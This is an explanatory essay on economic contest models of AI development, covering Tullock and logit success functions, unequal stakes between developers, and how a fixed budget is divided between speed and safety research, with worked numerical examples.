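# How AI developers with unequal stakes divide effort between safety and speed: contest models and their limits

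## What does it mean to call AI development a contest?

Several companies, and some states, are trying to build AI systems far more capable than those in use today. The first to succeed may gain a very large reward, in profit or in military and political power. Everyone, including the losers, also faces some chance that the technology fails or escapes control and harms them. Economists treat this as a contest, a game in which each player spends effort to improve its own chance of winning a prize and thereby reduces everyone else's.

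In an ordinary contest, such as a lawsuit or an election campaign, the players are purely rivals. AI development also exposes them all to a shared danger, and resources spent on winning can't be used to reduce it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a simple model of this trade-off, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival.

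The choice is a little less stark than that, because developers also have customers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) splits a developer's computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In Gan's illustrative full-speed case, half goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Such a developer could double its safety research without slowing down if it moved a ninth of its customers' computing power to safety.

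In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis thought he would. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which binds them to audits and safety controls. The accord has no penalties, as Gan points out, and doesn't limit the speed of development.

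### Players, prize and effort

Corchón's *The theory of contests* defines a contest as having players, a prize, efforts that the players choose, a cost of effort, and a rule that connects efforts to chances of winning. Here the players are AI developers, whether companies or state projects, and the prize is whatever being ahead brings. A developer's stake, V, is how much better off it would be if it won than if a rival won and nothing went wrong. Stakes can differ even when the prize is the same. A start-up that will fold unless it leads the market has a higher stake than a conglomerate with many other businesses. The player with the higher stake is called the favourite, and the other is called the underdog.

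Each developer chooses a speed effort, x, and a safety effort, s. Its best choice depends on what its rivals do, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anyone. All the developers may prefer that everyone go slower, but each may still lose by slowing down alone.

The rule that turns efforts into chances of winning is the contest success function. The most common one is the Tullock formula:

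p_i = x_i^α / Σ_j x_j^α

Each developer's speed effort is raised to the power α, and its chance of winning is its share of the resulting total. The exponent α measures how decisive differences in effort are. Suppose one developer puts 20 units of effort into speed and its only rival puts in 10. At α = 1, the first developer's chance of winning is 20/30, or 67 per cent. At α = 3, it is 8,000/(8,000 + 1,000), or 89 per cent. As α falls towards zero, effort matters less and each developer's chance approaches 50 per cent.

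p_i can also mean a player's share of the prize instead of its chance of winning all of it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) allows both interpretations, which are equivalent for a player that cares only about its average gain. Shares suit a market in which several companies sell competing models, while chances suit a race in which the first powerful system ends the competition.

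The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the formula in a 1980 article about lobbying, in which people spend money to win favours, such as monopolies, from governments. One of the later papers in Tullock (2005), *The Rent-Seeking Society*, describes lobbyists who buy as many lottery tickets as they like before the winning ticket is drawn from a hat. This is the case α = 1, where a player's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. The same volume opens with an example closer to AI, in which someone had argued to Tullock that the hope of a valuable patent draws too many people into the same research, so that science moves "too fast". Tullock replied that the waste could come from too little investment as well as too much, since a researcher who expects only a one-in-three chance of the patent will invest less in pursuing it.

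One defence of the Tullock formula is that it follows from a few plausible conditions. Corchón reports a result by the economist Stergios Skaperdas that these include two requirements: the units used to measure effort make no difference, and the odds between any two players do not depend on whether a third takes part. Corchón finds the condition about third players debatable, and in AI it could well fail, for instance if a newcomer mostly took customers and staff from one of the two leaders. Another defence, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review in *Contest Functions*, derives the formula from players whose performance depends partly on effort and partly on random shocks. A low α then means that luck matters a lot, so a lucky research bet can beat a much larger budget.

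### Certain victory, ratios and differences

At the far end of the scale is the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder is certain to win the prize. Jia and colleagues note that this is the limit of the Tullock formula as α goes to infinity. Where AI development lies between a lottery and an auction matters a good deal for safety, because a small lead is worth more in a more decisive race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

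In the Tullock formula, the chance of winning depends only on the ratio of efforts. The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed an alternative, the logit form, which uses the difference between efforts instead. With two players, the first player's chance is 1/(1 + exp(k(x_2 − x_1))), where k sets how much a given lead in effort raises the chance of winning. The table gives the chance of winning for the developer that puts in more effort.

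| Speed efforts | Tullock, α = 1 | Tullock, α = 3 | Logit, k = 0.1 | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 67% | 89% | 73% | 100% |
| 110 against 100 | 52% | 57% | 73% | 100% |
| 200 against 100 | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 against 0 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 100% |

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, was troubled by the bottom row. Under the Tullock formula, a player that makes no effort is certain to lose to a rival that makes any at all. Two players therefore can't both stay at zero, since the smallest effort by either would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent. Under the logit form, a small first effort raises that chance only slightly, so both can stay at zero. Hirshleifer showed that with k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, neither gains by making any effort. The logit form also allows a player with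 a much lower stake to give up altogether. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that at most one player makes any effort unless luck plays only a small part. An economist's choice of formula therefore partly determines whether developers could all hold back in the model.

There is a fair argument that the odds of winning an AI contest depend on the ratio of the developers' computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that a system's performance grows as a power of the computing power behind it, as experiments with neural networks suggest, and that a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. For equally efficient developers, these assumptions produce a Tullock contest in computing power, with the exponent on computing power as its decisiveness. At an exponent of 0.5, which Jensen and colleagues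 use for illustration, a developer with twice the computing power of its only rival has just a 59 per cent chance of winning. But a small lead in performance could be worth much more in the market or in a war than the share rule assumes.

### The first AI race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first well-known model of an AI race. It began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always builds the first AI, so luck plays no part once the scores are set. The winning project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

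If a team with capability 1.2 chooses safety 0.8, and a rival with capability 1.0 chooses safety 0.5, their scores (capability minus safety) are 0.4 and 0.5. The less capable team wins because it was less careful, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Teams' capabilities in the model are random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in talent and resources usually decide who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is small, skimping on safety can overturn almost any lead, and when µ is near zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

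The remaining ingredient is enmity, e, which measures how bad a rival's victory is. A team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's success as 1 − e. An enmity of 0.4 means, in the gloss of Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, that a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as disaster. A team that trims its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of taking the win from a rival, which is worth more the higher the enmity. It pays with a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so more enmity means less safety. (Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams which know more about capabilities can be more dangerous.)

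In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams differ in capability but all have the same enmity, so the model doesn't cover unequal stakes.

### Three ways for stakes to be unequal

A developer in these models cares about three outcomes: it wins safely, a rival wins safely, or there is a disaster. If a rival's safe win is worth zero to the developer, its own safe win is worth V, the stake, and a disaster is worth −D, where D is the disaster loss. The loss-to-stake ratio, d = D/V, is how many percentage points the developer's chance of a safe win must rise for it to accept one more percentage point of disaster risk. A developer with d = 9 needs at least nine points, while one with d = 0.5 needs at least half a point.

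Developers can differ in the value of winning, as the start-up and the conglomerate do. They can also differ in the loss from disaster, since a government may count harm to its whole population while a company's shareholders can lose no more than they put in. Jensen and colleagues set the value of winning at 1 and give each player its own loss from disaster, so that loss equals d. Polborn instead sets every player's loss from disaster at 1 and lets the value of winning vary.

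The value of a rival's safe victory is easier to overlook. Suppose two developers both rate their own success at 100 and disaster at 0. One rates a rival's safe win at 60, so its stake is 40, its disaster loss is 60, and d is 1.5. The other distrusts its rival and rates the same event at 10, so its stake is 90, its disaster loss is 10, and d is about 0.11. Distrust raises the stake and lowers the disaster loss, so the second developer will run more than ten times the risk for the same improvement in its chances, even though both rate their own success and disaster the same.

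Polborn discusses an extreme case, the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, feared that an atomic bomb might set off the oceans or the atmosphere. At first he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any such risk, which amounts to an infinite d. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million for that risk. If the bomb raised the chance of winning the war by, say, ten percentage points, that limit implies a disaster loss roughly 33,000 times the stake.

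When a developer's resources are fixed, the ratio alone determines how it splits them. If it can buy more chips or hire more people, the absolute size of its stake also matters, because that determines how much it is willing to spend.

### Who causes the disaster?

Economists make three assumptions about where the danger comes from. Under winner-only risk, which Armstrong and colleagues adopt, the winner's safety effort alone decides whether disaster happens. Under independent risk, the base case of Jensen and colleagues, each developer has its own probability of causing a disaster, so the world is safe only if none of them does. Under weakest-link risk, the least careful developer alone sets the chance of disaster. Polborn takes this idea from Hirshleifer's work on public goods and applies it to a technology with an unknown danger threshold. If the least restrained system does not cross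 the threshold, no other system will.

In the earlier example, one developer spends 20 units on speed and the other spends 10. Suppose the faster one has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and the slower one a 90 per cent chance. The chance of disaster is then 46 per cent under independent risk (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) and 40 per cent under weakest-link risk. Under winner-only risk it is 30 per cent at α = 1 and 37 per cent at α = 3, because the faster, riskier developer wins more often when the contest is more decisive.

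The right assumption depends on what could go wrong. If the danger lies in each developer's own mistakes, the risks are separate and each developer adds to the total. If it lies in some fact common to all advanced systems, such as whether anyone can control them beyond a certain level of autonomy, the most reckless developer determines the risk for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh make a related assumption, in which only the leader's technology matters and the danger grows as the leader advances it.

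The assumptions also affect whether careful developers are right to argue that they must stay ahead because their rivals would be worse. Under winner-only risk they can be right, because a careful developer that gets faster without becoming less safe lowers the chance of disaster. Under weakest-link risk, its winning does not change the danger, which still depends on the careless rival. Under independent risk, winning does not help either, and any safety effort the careful developer gives up to win makes disaster more likely.

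## How hard does each side compete when one values winning more?

Suppose for now that the race carries no safety risk, so a developer cares only about whether it wins and how much effort the race takes. This is the standard Tullock contest with unequal stakes, which economists solved long before anyone applied it to AI. Models that add safety build on the same solution.

### The two-player solution

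Developer 1 has a stake of V1, and developer 2 has a stake of V2, which is no larger. Both measure speed effort in the same money as their stakes, so one unit of effort costs 1. They know each other's stakes and choose at the same time. With α = 1, developer 1 expects to gain

V1 · x1/(x1 + x2) − x1

An extra unit of effort raises developer 1's chance of winning by about x2/(x1 + x2)², the derivative of its share of total effort. The extra unit is worth buying as long as this increase, multiplied by the stake, exceeds the unit's cost of 1. The increase shrinks as x1 grows, so developer 1 has a single best effort, where

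V1 · x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1

Developer 2's condition is the same with the roles swapped:

V2 · x1/(x1 + x2)² = 1

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so V1 · x2 = V2 · x1. The two efforts therefore stand in the same ratio as the two stakes, and developer 1's chance of winning is

p1 = V1/(V1 + V2)

To find how much each spends, replace x2 in the first condition with x1 · V2/V1. Total effort becomes x1 · (V1 + V2)/V1, and the condition simplifies to V1² · V2 = x1 · (V1 + V2)². Solving for x1, and doing the same for developer 2, gives

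x1 = V1 · V1V2/(V1 + V2)²

x2 = V2 · V1V2/(V1 + V2)²

If both stakes are 100, each developer spends 25 and wins half the time, so each expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. If both spent only 1, each would still win half the time and would expect to gain 49, but each would then have an incentive to spend more.

If the underdog's stake falls to 25, the favourite spends 16, the underdog spends 4, and the favourite wins 80 per cent of the time. The favourite's expected gain is 80 − 16 = 64, which would drop to about 61 if it either cut its effort to 10 or raised it to 25. The underdog's expected gain is 5 − 4 = 1, slightly more than the zero it would get by staying out.

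Both developers spend 16 per cent of their stakes, and the two percentages would be equal for any pair of stakes. When either developer raises its effort by 1 per cent, the odds shift by 1 per cent in its favour and its chance of winning rises by p1 · p2 percentage points. With chances of 80 and 20 per cent, that is 0.16 of a percentage point. This increase is worth 0.16 to the favourite and 0.04 to the underdog, which in each case equals 1 per cent of the developer's effort. Each developer therefore spends the fraction p1 · p2 of its stake.

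That fraction is highest, at a quarter, when the chances are even. In a more lopsided contest, a bit more effort is less likely to change the result, so both sides spend a smaller fraction of what they stand to gain. Total effort in the example falls from 50 to 20, partly because the underdog cares less than before. Inequality also lowers effort on its own. Two developers with stakes of 62.5 each, which add up to the same 125 as stakes of 100 and 25, would spend 31.25 in total instead of 20.

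### When one stake rises

Starting from stakes of 100 and 25, the effect of raising a stake depends on whose it is.

| Stakes | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favourite's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 25 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 80% |
| 100 and 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 100 and 100 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50% |
| 200 and 25 | 19.8 | 2.5 | 22.2 | 89% |

Raising the underdog's stake makes both developers work harder, while raising the favourite's stake makes the favourite work harder and the underdog work less.

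The reason lies in how each side responds to the other's effort. A developer's best response to a rival's effort of x2 is √(V1 · x2) − x2. For a stake V1 of 100, this rises until the rival's effort reaches 25, then falls, reaching zero when the rival's effort reaches 100. The two efforts are equal at the turning point. A developer that is ahead responds to a stronger challenge by raising its effort, because the race is closer and effort matters more. A developer that is behind responds to a stronger leader by reducing its effort. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) describes the same pattern, in which a player with a high chance of winning tends to raise its effort when the other's stake rises, while a player that is losing tends to give up.

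The underdog's stake affects total effort more than the favourite's does. At α = 1, total effort is V1V2/(V1 + V2), so doubling the underdog's stake from 25 to 50 raises it by two-thirds, while doubling the favourite's from 100 to 200 raises it by only a ninth. Total effort always stays below the underdog's stake, so the favourite never needs to put in as much as 25 against a rival whose stake is 25, however much it values winning.

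In the basic contest model, a developer that values winning very highly discourages a rival that values it much less. The leader competes harder when that rival begins to care more about winning. This fits poorly with a common story about AI races, in which a single company obsessed with winning forces all the others to speed up.

### More and less decisive contests

For other values of α, the same steps give a similar answer. A 1 per cent increase in effort now raises a developer's chance of winning by α · p1 · p2 percentage points, so each developer spends that fraction of its stake:

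x_i = α · p1 · p2 · V_i

The efforts are still in proportion to the stakes, but the formula for the chance of winning raises each effort to the power α, so the favourite's chance is V1^α/(V1^α + V2^α). With stakes of 100 and 25 and α = 0.5, the favourite spends 11.1, the underdog spends 2.8, and the favourite wins two times in three.

This solution works only if the underdog doesn't expect a loss. Its expected prize is p2 · V2, and it spends α · p1 times that amount, so it makes a loss if α · p1 is greater than 1. Substituting the favourite's chance into this requirement gives the condition

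α ≤ 1 + (V2/V1)^α

When this condition holds, the contest has a pure equilibrium, in which each side chooses a single level of effort. With equal stakes, the condition allows any α up to 2. With stakes of 100 and 50 the limit is about 1.38, and with stakes of 100 and 25 it is about 1.19.

*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) summarises what economists know about contests beyond this limit. Between the limit and α = 2, the equilibrium is semi-mixed, meaning that the favourite chooses a single level of effort while the underdog randomises between staying out and making a serious attempt. With α = 1.5 and stakes of 100 and 25, the favourite spends 13.2. The underdog stays out about 60 per cent of the time and otherwise spends 8.3, about twice what it would spend at α = 1.

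Above α = 2, both sides randomise, and their average efforts and chances of winning are the same as in an all-pay auction. In the auction with stakes of 100 and 25, the favourite picks any effort between 0 and 25 with equal likelihood. The underdog stays out three-quarters of the time and otherwise chooses its effort the same way. Neither can do better by changing strategy. If the underdog chooses an effort of 10, it wins 40 per cent of the time, so its expected winnings are 10, equal to its effort. If the favourite chooses an effort of 10, it wins whenever the underdog stays out and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. That is 85 per cent overall, for an expected gain of 75 after subtracting its effort, and any other effort up to 25 would give it the same gain.

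Companies don't set their research budgets at random, so such an equilibrium is usually taken to mean that rivals can't predict a company's budget and that they could exploit any predictable choice. For example, an underdog certain to spend 10 would lose every time to a favourite that spent slightly more. Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proved that the equilibrium is unique for α up to 2, so in this range there is no question of which equilibrium the two sides will reach.

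Decisiveness affects total effort very differently in equal and unequal contests:

| Stakes | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Highest total | α = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 | 50 | 100, at α = 2 or more | 100 |
| 100 and 50 | 18.2 | 33.3 | 41.6, at α ≈ 1.38 | 37.5 |
| 100 and 25 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 20.2, at α ≈ 1.11 | 15.6 |

When stakes are equal, total effort rises as the contest becomes more decisive, until at α = 2 it equals the value of the prize. Sahm shows that when stakes are unequal, total effort rises and then falls as α increases, because the underdog starts to drop out and the favourite can then make less effort. The more unequal the stakes, the lower the α at which total effort peaks. The favourite's chance of winning keeps rising until α = 2. With stakes of 100 and 25, it rises from 80 per cent at α = 1 to 87.5 per cent at α = 2.

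When α is 2 or more, raising the favourite's stake can reduce total effort. If the favourite's stake doubles from 100 to 200 while the underdog's stays at 25, expected total effort falls from 15.6 to 14.1. The favourite's average effort stays at 12.5, but the underdog stays out more often, now seven times in eight.

How decisive AI development really is remains hard to judge, and the answer matters less for a race between unequals than for a race between equals. Between developers with similar stakes, a change from α = 1 to α = 2 doubles the effort put into speed. When one stake is four times the other, the same change reduces it by about a fifth. (All these figures assume that both sides calculate correctly. In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than the formulas predict.)

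### Who stays out

With two players and α = 1, the underdog always makes some effort, however small its stake, but with three or more players, some may make none.

Let X be the total effort of all the players. Player i's condition for its best effort is now V_i · (X − x_i)/X² = 1, which gives

x_i = X · (1 − X/V_i)

A player competes only if its own stake, V_i, is greater than X, the total effort of everyone in the contest. A player's first unit of effort raises its chance of winning by roughly 1/X, which is worth V_i/X to that player. If V_i/X is less than 1, the gain doesn't justify the effort, and later units are worth even less.

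Adding up the efforts of the n players that do compete gives their total:

X = (n − 1)/(1/V_1 + 1/V_2 + … + 1/V_n)

*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to study freelancers who choose which online competitions to enter. To find out who competes, one starts with the two players with the highest stakes and calculates their total effort. One then adds players in descending order of stake, recalculating the total each time, as long as the next player's stake exceeds the current total. The equilibrium is unique, and at least two players always compete.

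If three players have stakes of 100, 100 and 25, the two leaders spend 25 each, for a total of 50. The third player stays out, as would any third player with a stake of 50 or less. It would compete if it faced only one leader. With a stake of 60, it would compete against both, but it would spend only about 5 and win 9 per cent of the time, while each leader would spend 24.8.

The developers that stay in a crowded race are therefore those that most want to win. A company content to let someone else build advanced AI leaves first, even if it would have built it well.

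The effect of another competitor on everyone else is less obvious. Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, shows that adding a player raises total spending and lowers each existing player's chance of winning, while an individual player may spend either more or less than before. Both responses are easy to produce with the formula:

- If a third developer with a stake of 100 joins two others with the same stake, each of the original two cuts its effort from 25 to 22.2. Total effort rises from 50 to 66.7.
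- If a developer with a stake of 25 joins a race between stakes of 100 and 25, the favourite raises its effort from 16 to 17.3, while the original underdog cuts its effort from 4 to 2.5. Total effort rises from 20 to 22.2.
- If a developer with a stake of 100 joins the same race, the favourite raises its effort from 16 to 25, and the original underdog gives up. Total effort rises from 20 to 50.

In the last case, there are still two active developers, but the race is two and a half times as intense. Counting competitors can fail to show this difference at all. A dominant developer with several weak rivals may be under far less pressure than a developer with one rival that values the prize equally.

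### A race to the break-even point

In the Tullock contest, the underdog in a two-player race at least tries. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a much starker result, in which normally only one team competes. They call their model an all-pay contest because losers pay for their effort too, but it isn't an all-pay auction, since the biggest spender can still lose. In their model, team i's chance of building AGI first is

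p_i = a_i · x_i/(b_i + x_1 + x_2)

Here a_i is the highest chance of success that team i's technology allows, and b_i measures how difficult the research is for that team. Both teams can fail, which can't happen in an ordinary Tullock contest. The prize is worth 1, and team i pays c_i for each unit of investment.

The important assumption concerns what the teams want. They maximise their chance of winning, not their profit, and the only limit on their spending is that they must expect to break even. Team i breaks even when total investment reaches

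ρ_i = a_i/c_i − b_i

which Naudé and Dimitri call its competition coefficient. The team with the higher coefficient goes on investing until the total reaches that figure. At that level, any investment by the other team would lose money, so the other team stays out.

Suppose both teams have b = 10 and c = 0.01, and their highest chances of success are 0.8 and 0.6. Their competition coefficients are then 70 and 50. The first team invests 70 and succeeds with a probability of 70 per cent, just enough to cover its costs. The second team invests nothing, and would still invest nothing if its coefficient were 69. Two teams can both compete only if their coefficients are equal, and then any division of the total investment between them is an equilibrium.

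The result depends heavily on the teams' goals. If both teams in the example maximised profit, both would compete, investing about 20 and 12. If only the more capable team maximised profit, it would invest 15, while the less capable team, still determined to win with any investment it could cover, would invest 35. The less capable team would then have a 35 per cent chance of success, against 20 per cent for its more capable rival. Naudé and Dimitri argue more generally that a leader that cares about profit leaves room for a follower to compete. In this example, the follower may even become the likelier winner if it cares less about profit than the leader does.

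Which goal is more realistic probably depends on the developer. A listed company with impatient shareholders is likely to behave more like a profit maximiser. A government, or a founder who controls a company, may come closer to spending as much as the project can cover if they believe that AGI will decide the future. The model's literal prediction of a single competitor is wrong, since five AI developers signed the September 2026 White House accord alone. Naudé and Dimitri read the result loosely, as a reason to expect at most about half a dozen serious competitors. They find this reassuring because Armstrong and colleagues had found that more teams make a race more dangerous.

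They propose that governments tax the winner, at a higher rate the less friendly its AGI is. A tax at rate t lowers the competition coefficient to (1 − t) · a_i/c_i − b_i. In the example, a tax of 50 per cent would cut the leading team's investment from 70 to 30, and a tax of 87.5 per cent or more would cut it to zero. They also favour second prizes for useful systems that fall short of AGI. Governments could offer these prizes by buying such systems and setting conditions on how developers build them. They also suggest changing patent law, because an AGI that could generate its own patents would make the prize even larger.

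The tax reduces investment, while a second prize increases it and so raises the chance that somebody builds AGI. Naudé and Dimitri accept this and conclude that second prizes would make public control more urgent. The tax deters a developer only if the government can measure how friendly the finished system is and can still collect money from whoever controls it. Neither condition seems likely to hold in the worst outcomes.

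### Higher stake or greater ability

A developer may pull ahead because it values winning more or because it is better at the work, and outside observers may not be able to tell which.

*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies players who value the prize equally but have different costs per unit of effort. In equilibrium both players spend the same amount, so the player with the lower cost exerts more effort. Suppose both stakes are 100, α is 1, and a unit of effort costs the first developer 1 and the second developer 4. Each spends 16, which gets the first developer 16 units of effort and the second 4, and the first wins 80 per cent of the time.

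These efforts and chances are the same as with stakes of 100 and 25 and equal costs. An observer who saw only the quality of the two developers' systems couldn't tell a less able rival from a less interested one. An observer who also saw their accounts could, because the less able developer spends 16 and the less interested one spends 4.

Lower costs can make up for a smaller stake, and a larger stake can make up for higher costs. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) derives a formula for any number of players in which effort depends only on each player's cost per unit divided by its stake. With three players, the one with the highest ratio stays out if its ratio is at least the sum of the other two. The developer with a stake of 25 that stayed out against two rivals with stakes of 100 would therefore join the race if its costs fell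 to less than half of theirs. A technical breakthrough or a supply of cheap chips can thus bring in a developer without changing its stake.

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues call the two advantages motivation and strength, but they model strength differently. They give each player its own exponent in the Tullock formula, so a stronger player gets better returns from additional effort. Each player then spends a share of its stake equal to its own exponent times p1 · p2. A player with an exponent of 1 therefore spends twice as large a share of its stake as a rival with an exponent of 0.5, whatever the stakes are. Lower costs don't make the shares differ. In the example from Fan and colleagues' model, each developer spends 16 per cent of its stake. An observer could therefore use the share a developer spends to judge whether its effort brings better returns, but only if the observer already knew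 the stake.

If each side has its own exponent, the chances of winning depend on the units in which effort is measured, which violates one of the conditions Skaperdas used to justify the Tullock formula. For most purposes, it is safer to represent a side's ability by its cost per unit of effort.

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues show that unequal stakes have no effect on effort if the winner can sell the prize. Suppose the stakes are 100 and 25, α is 1, and a losing favourite can buy the prize from the underdog for 60. The underdog competes for 60 because that is what it would receive from the sale. The favourite also competes for 60 because winning saves it from paying that price. Each developer spends 15 and wins half the time, and total effort rises from 20 without resale to 30 with it. Differences in ability still matter as much as they did without resale.

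Sales of this kind happen in technology markets, where a large company can buy a successful start-up or license its product. The prize then goes to whoever values it most, but the prospect of a sale can also make the race more intense, as in this example. A sale is much harder to imagine when the stake is a military advantage, or when one side wants to win because it fears what its rival would do with the technology.

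## How does a developer divide a fixed budget between speed and safety?

In the contests described so far, a developer spent money on speed and kept whatever it didn't spend. Over a year or two, though, its supply of chips and researchers is roughly fixed, and it can put whatever it doesn't use for speed into safety. Shifting resources from safety to speed then raises both its chance of winning and the chance that a win ends in disaster. This overturns the most basic result of the standard contest, that a developer with a higher stake competes harder.

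### When more speed is worth the risk

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a blog post based largely on joint work with Nuño Sempere, gives a rule for when a developer should move resources from safety to speed. There are two developers, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Let p be the first developer's chance of winning, q1 the chance that its AI is safe if it wins, and q2 the same chance for its rival. The developer counts a disaster as 0, its own safe win as a, and its rival's safe win as b, which is less than a. Its expected value is

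p · a · q1 + (1 − p) · b · q2

Suppose it moves a small amount of effort from safety to speed, which raises p by Δp and lowers q1 by Δq. In the cases where the extra speed turns a loss into a win, the developer gains a · q1 − b · q2. In the cases where it would have won anyway, it loses a · Δq. The move pays if

Δp · (a · q1 − b · q2) > p · a · Δq

Dividing both sides by Δp · a · q1 and rearranging gives the rule:

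(Δq/q1)/(Δp/p) < 1 − (b · q2)/(a · q1)

The left side is the relative fall in safety divided by the relative rise in the chance of winning. The right side is the relative loss if the rival wins, meaning the fraction of the value of its own win that the developer loses when the rival wins instead.

Suppose a developer has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Its AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance, and the developer values a safe win by the rival half as much as its own. It could raise its chance of winning to 42 per cent by letting its AI's chance of being safe fall to 78 per cent. The left side is the 2.5 per cent fall in safety divided by the 5 per cent rise in the chance of winning, or 0.5. The right side is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7/0.8, or 0.56, so the move is just worthwhile. If the developer valued a safe win by the rival 70 per cent as much as its own,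 the right side would be 0.39 and it should keep its current division of the budget.

The right side can also be negative. If the developer's AI would have a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 90 per cent chance, and the developer values the rival's success at 80 per cent of its own, then a win by the rival is worth 0.72 to the developer and its own win only 0.70. The developer would do better to lose, so it should move effort into safety until its own win is worth more to it than the rival's.

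The rule also applies to a developer that has no rivals but is working to a deadline. Here failure takes the place of a rival's win, and it leaves the world as it was. If a later attempt by wiser people would probably go better, the developer should spend its whole budget on safety.

The rule depends on the values a and b only through their ratio, so a developer that cares ten times as much about everything makes the same choice.

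Real developers may not reason like this. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that such models assume developers choose safety measures by how much safety each one adds for its cost, which isn't necessarily true. A company might instead take whatever precautions its regulators or staff insist on and put the rest of its budget into speed.

### Why a cliff leads to the bottom

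Suppose two developers have equal budgets, and whichever spends more on speed is certain to win. Each developer's chance of building a safe AI equals the share of its budget that it spends on safety. If both put 30 per cent into speed, each wins half the time and has a 35 per cent chance of a safe win. If one of them moves to 31 per cent, it wins every time, and its chance of a safe win rises to 69 per cent. Its rival then moves to 32 per cent, and so on. Neither has a reason to stop until both spend everything on speed and disaster is certain.

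*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* describes the payoffs as a landscape with a cliff along the line where the two efforts are equal. A step across the line brings a sizeable gain however small the step is, so the loss of safety can be negligible. As the step gets smaller, the relative rise in the chance of winning stays large, so the left side of the rule shrinks towards zero and falls below any positive relative loss.

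Goodwill between the developers doesn't prevent this. If each thought its rival's safe AI 99 per cent as good as its own, they would make smaller cuts but still reach the lowest level of safety. Fear of disaster doesn't prevent it either, because each cut adds almost nothing to the danger that the rival already poses.

In a Tullock contest, the chance of winning rises gradually with speed effort. With α = 1 and equal efforts, 1 per cent more speed effort raises a developer's chance of winning by only half of 1 per cent. If the developer spends a tenth of its budget on speed, that increase lowers its safety from 90 to 89.9 per cent. The left side of the rule is then 0.22, so the increase is worthwhile unless the developer thinks its rival's success is at least 78 per cent as good as its own. If it already spends half its budget on speed, the left side is 2. The right side can't be more than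 1, so the developer should shift effort back to safety. Unless it values its rival's success that highly, its equilibrium spending on speed is therefore between a tenth and half of its budget.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so a small cut in safety can change the winner, but differences in capability limit how much safety teams give up. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team picks a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. At that level, the second team would have to cut its own safety so far to get ahead that it prefers to lose. With enmity at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 if its lead is 0.3, but only 0.2 if its lead is 0.1.

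The cliff also helps to explain why more knowledge can be dangerous in that model, since a team can plan to step just over the edge only if it knows where the edge is. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the model's formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If everyone knows every capability, the chance is 42 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced the cliff with a slope and found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive.

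One reader of the 2018 post argued that real races mostly have no cliff, because nobody knows who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. That seems right for today's commercial market, but less clearly right for a race in which the first system able to do AI research by itself pulls away from all the others.

### Reckless rivals

Developers often defend speed by pointing to a rival that would be less careful. This argument is strongest for a developer that doesn't care who wins, as long as the winner's AI is safe.

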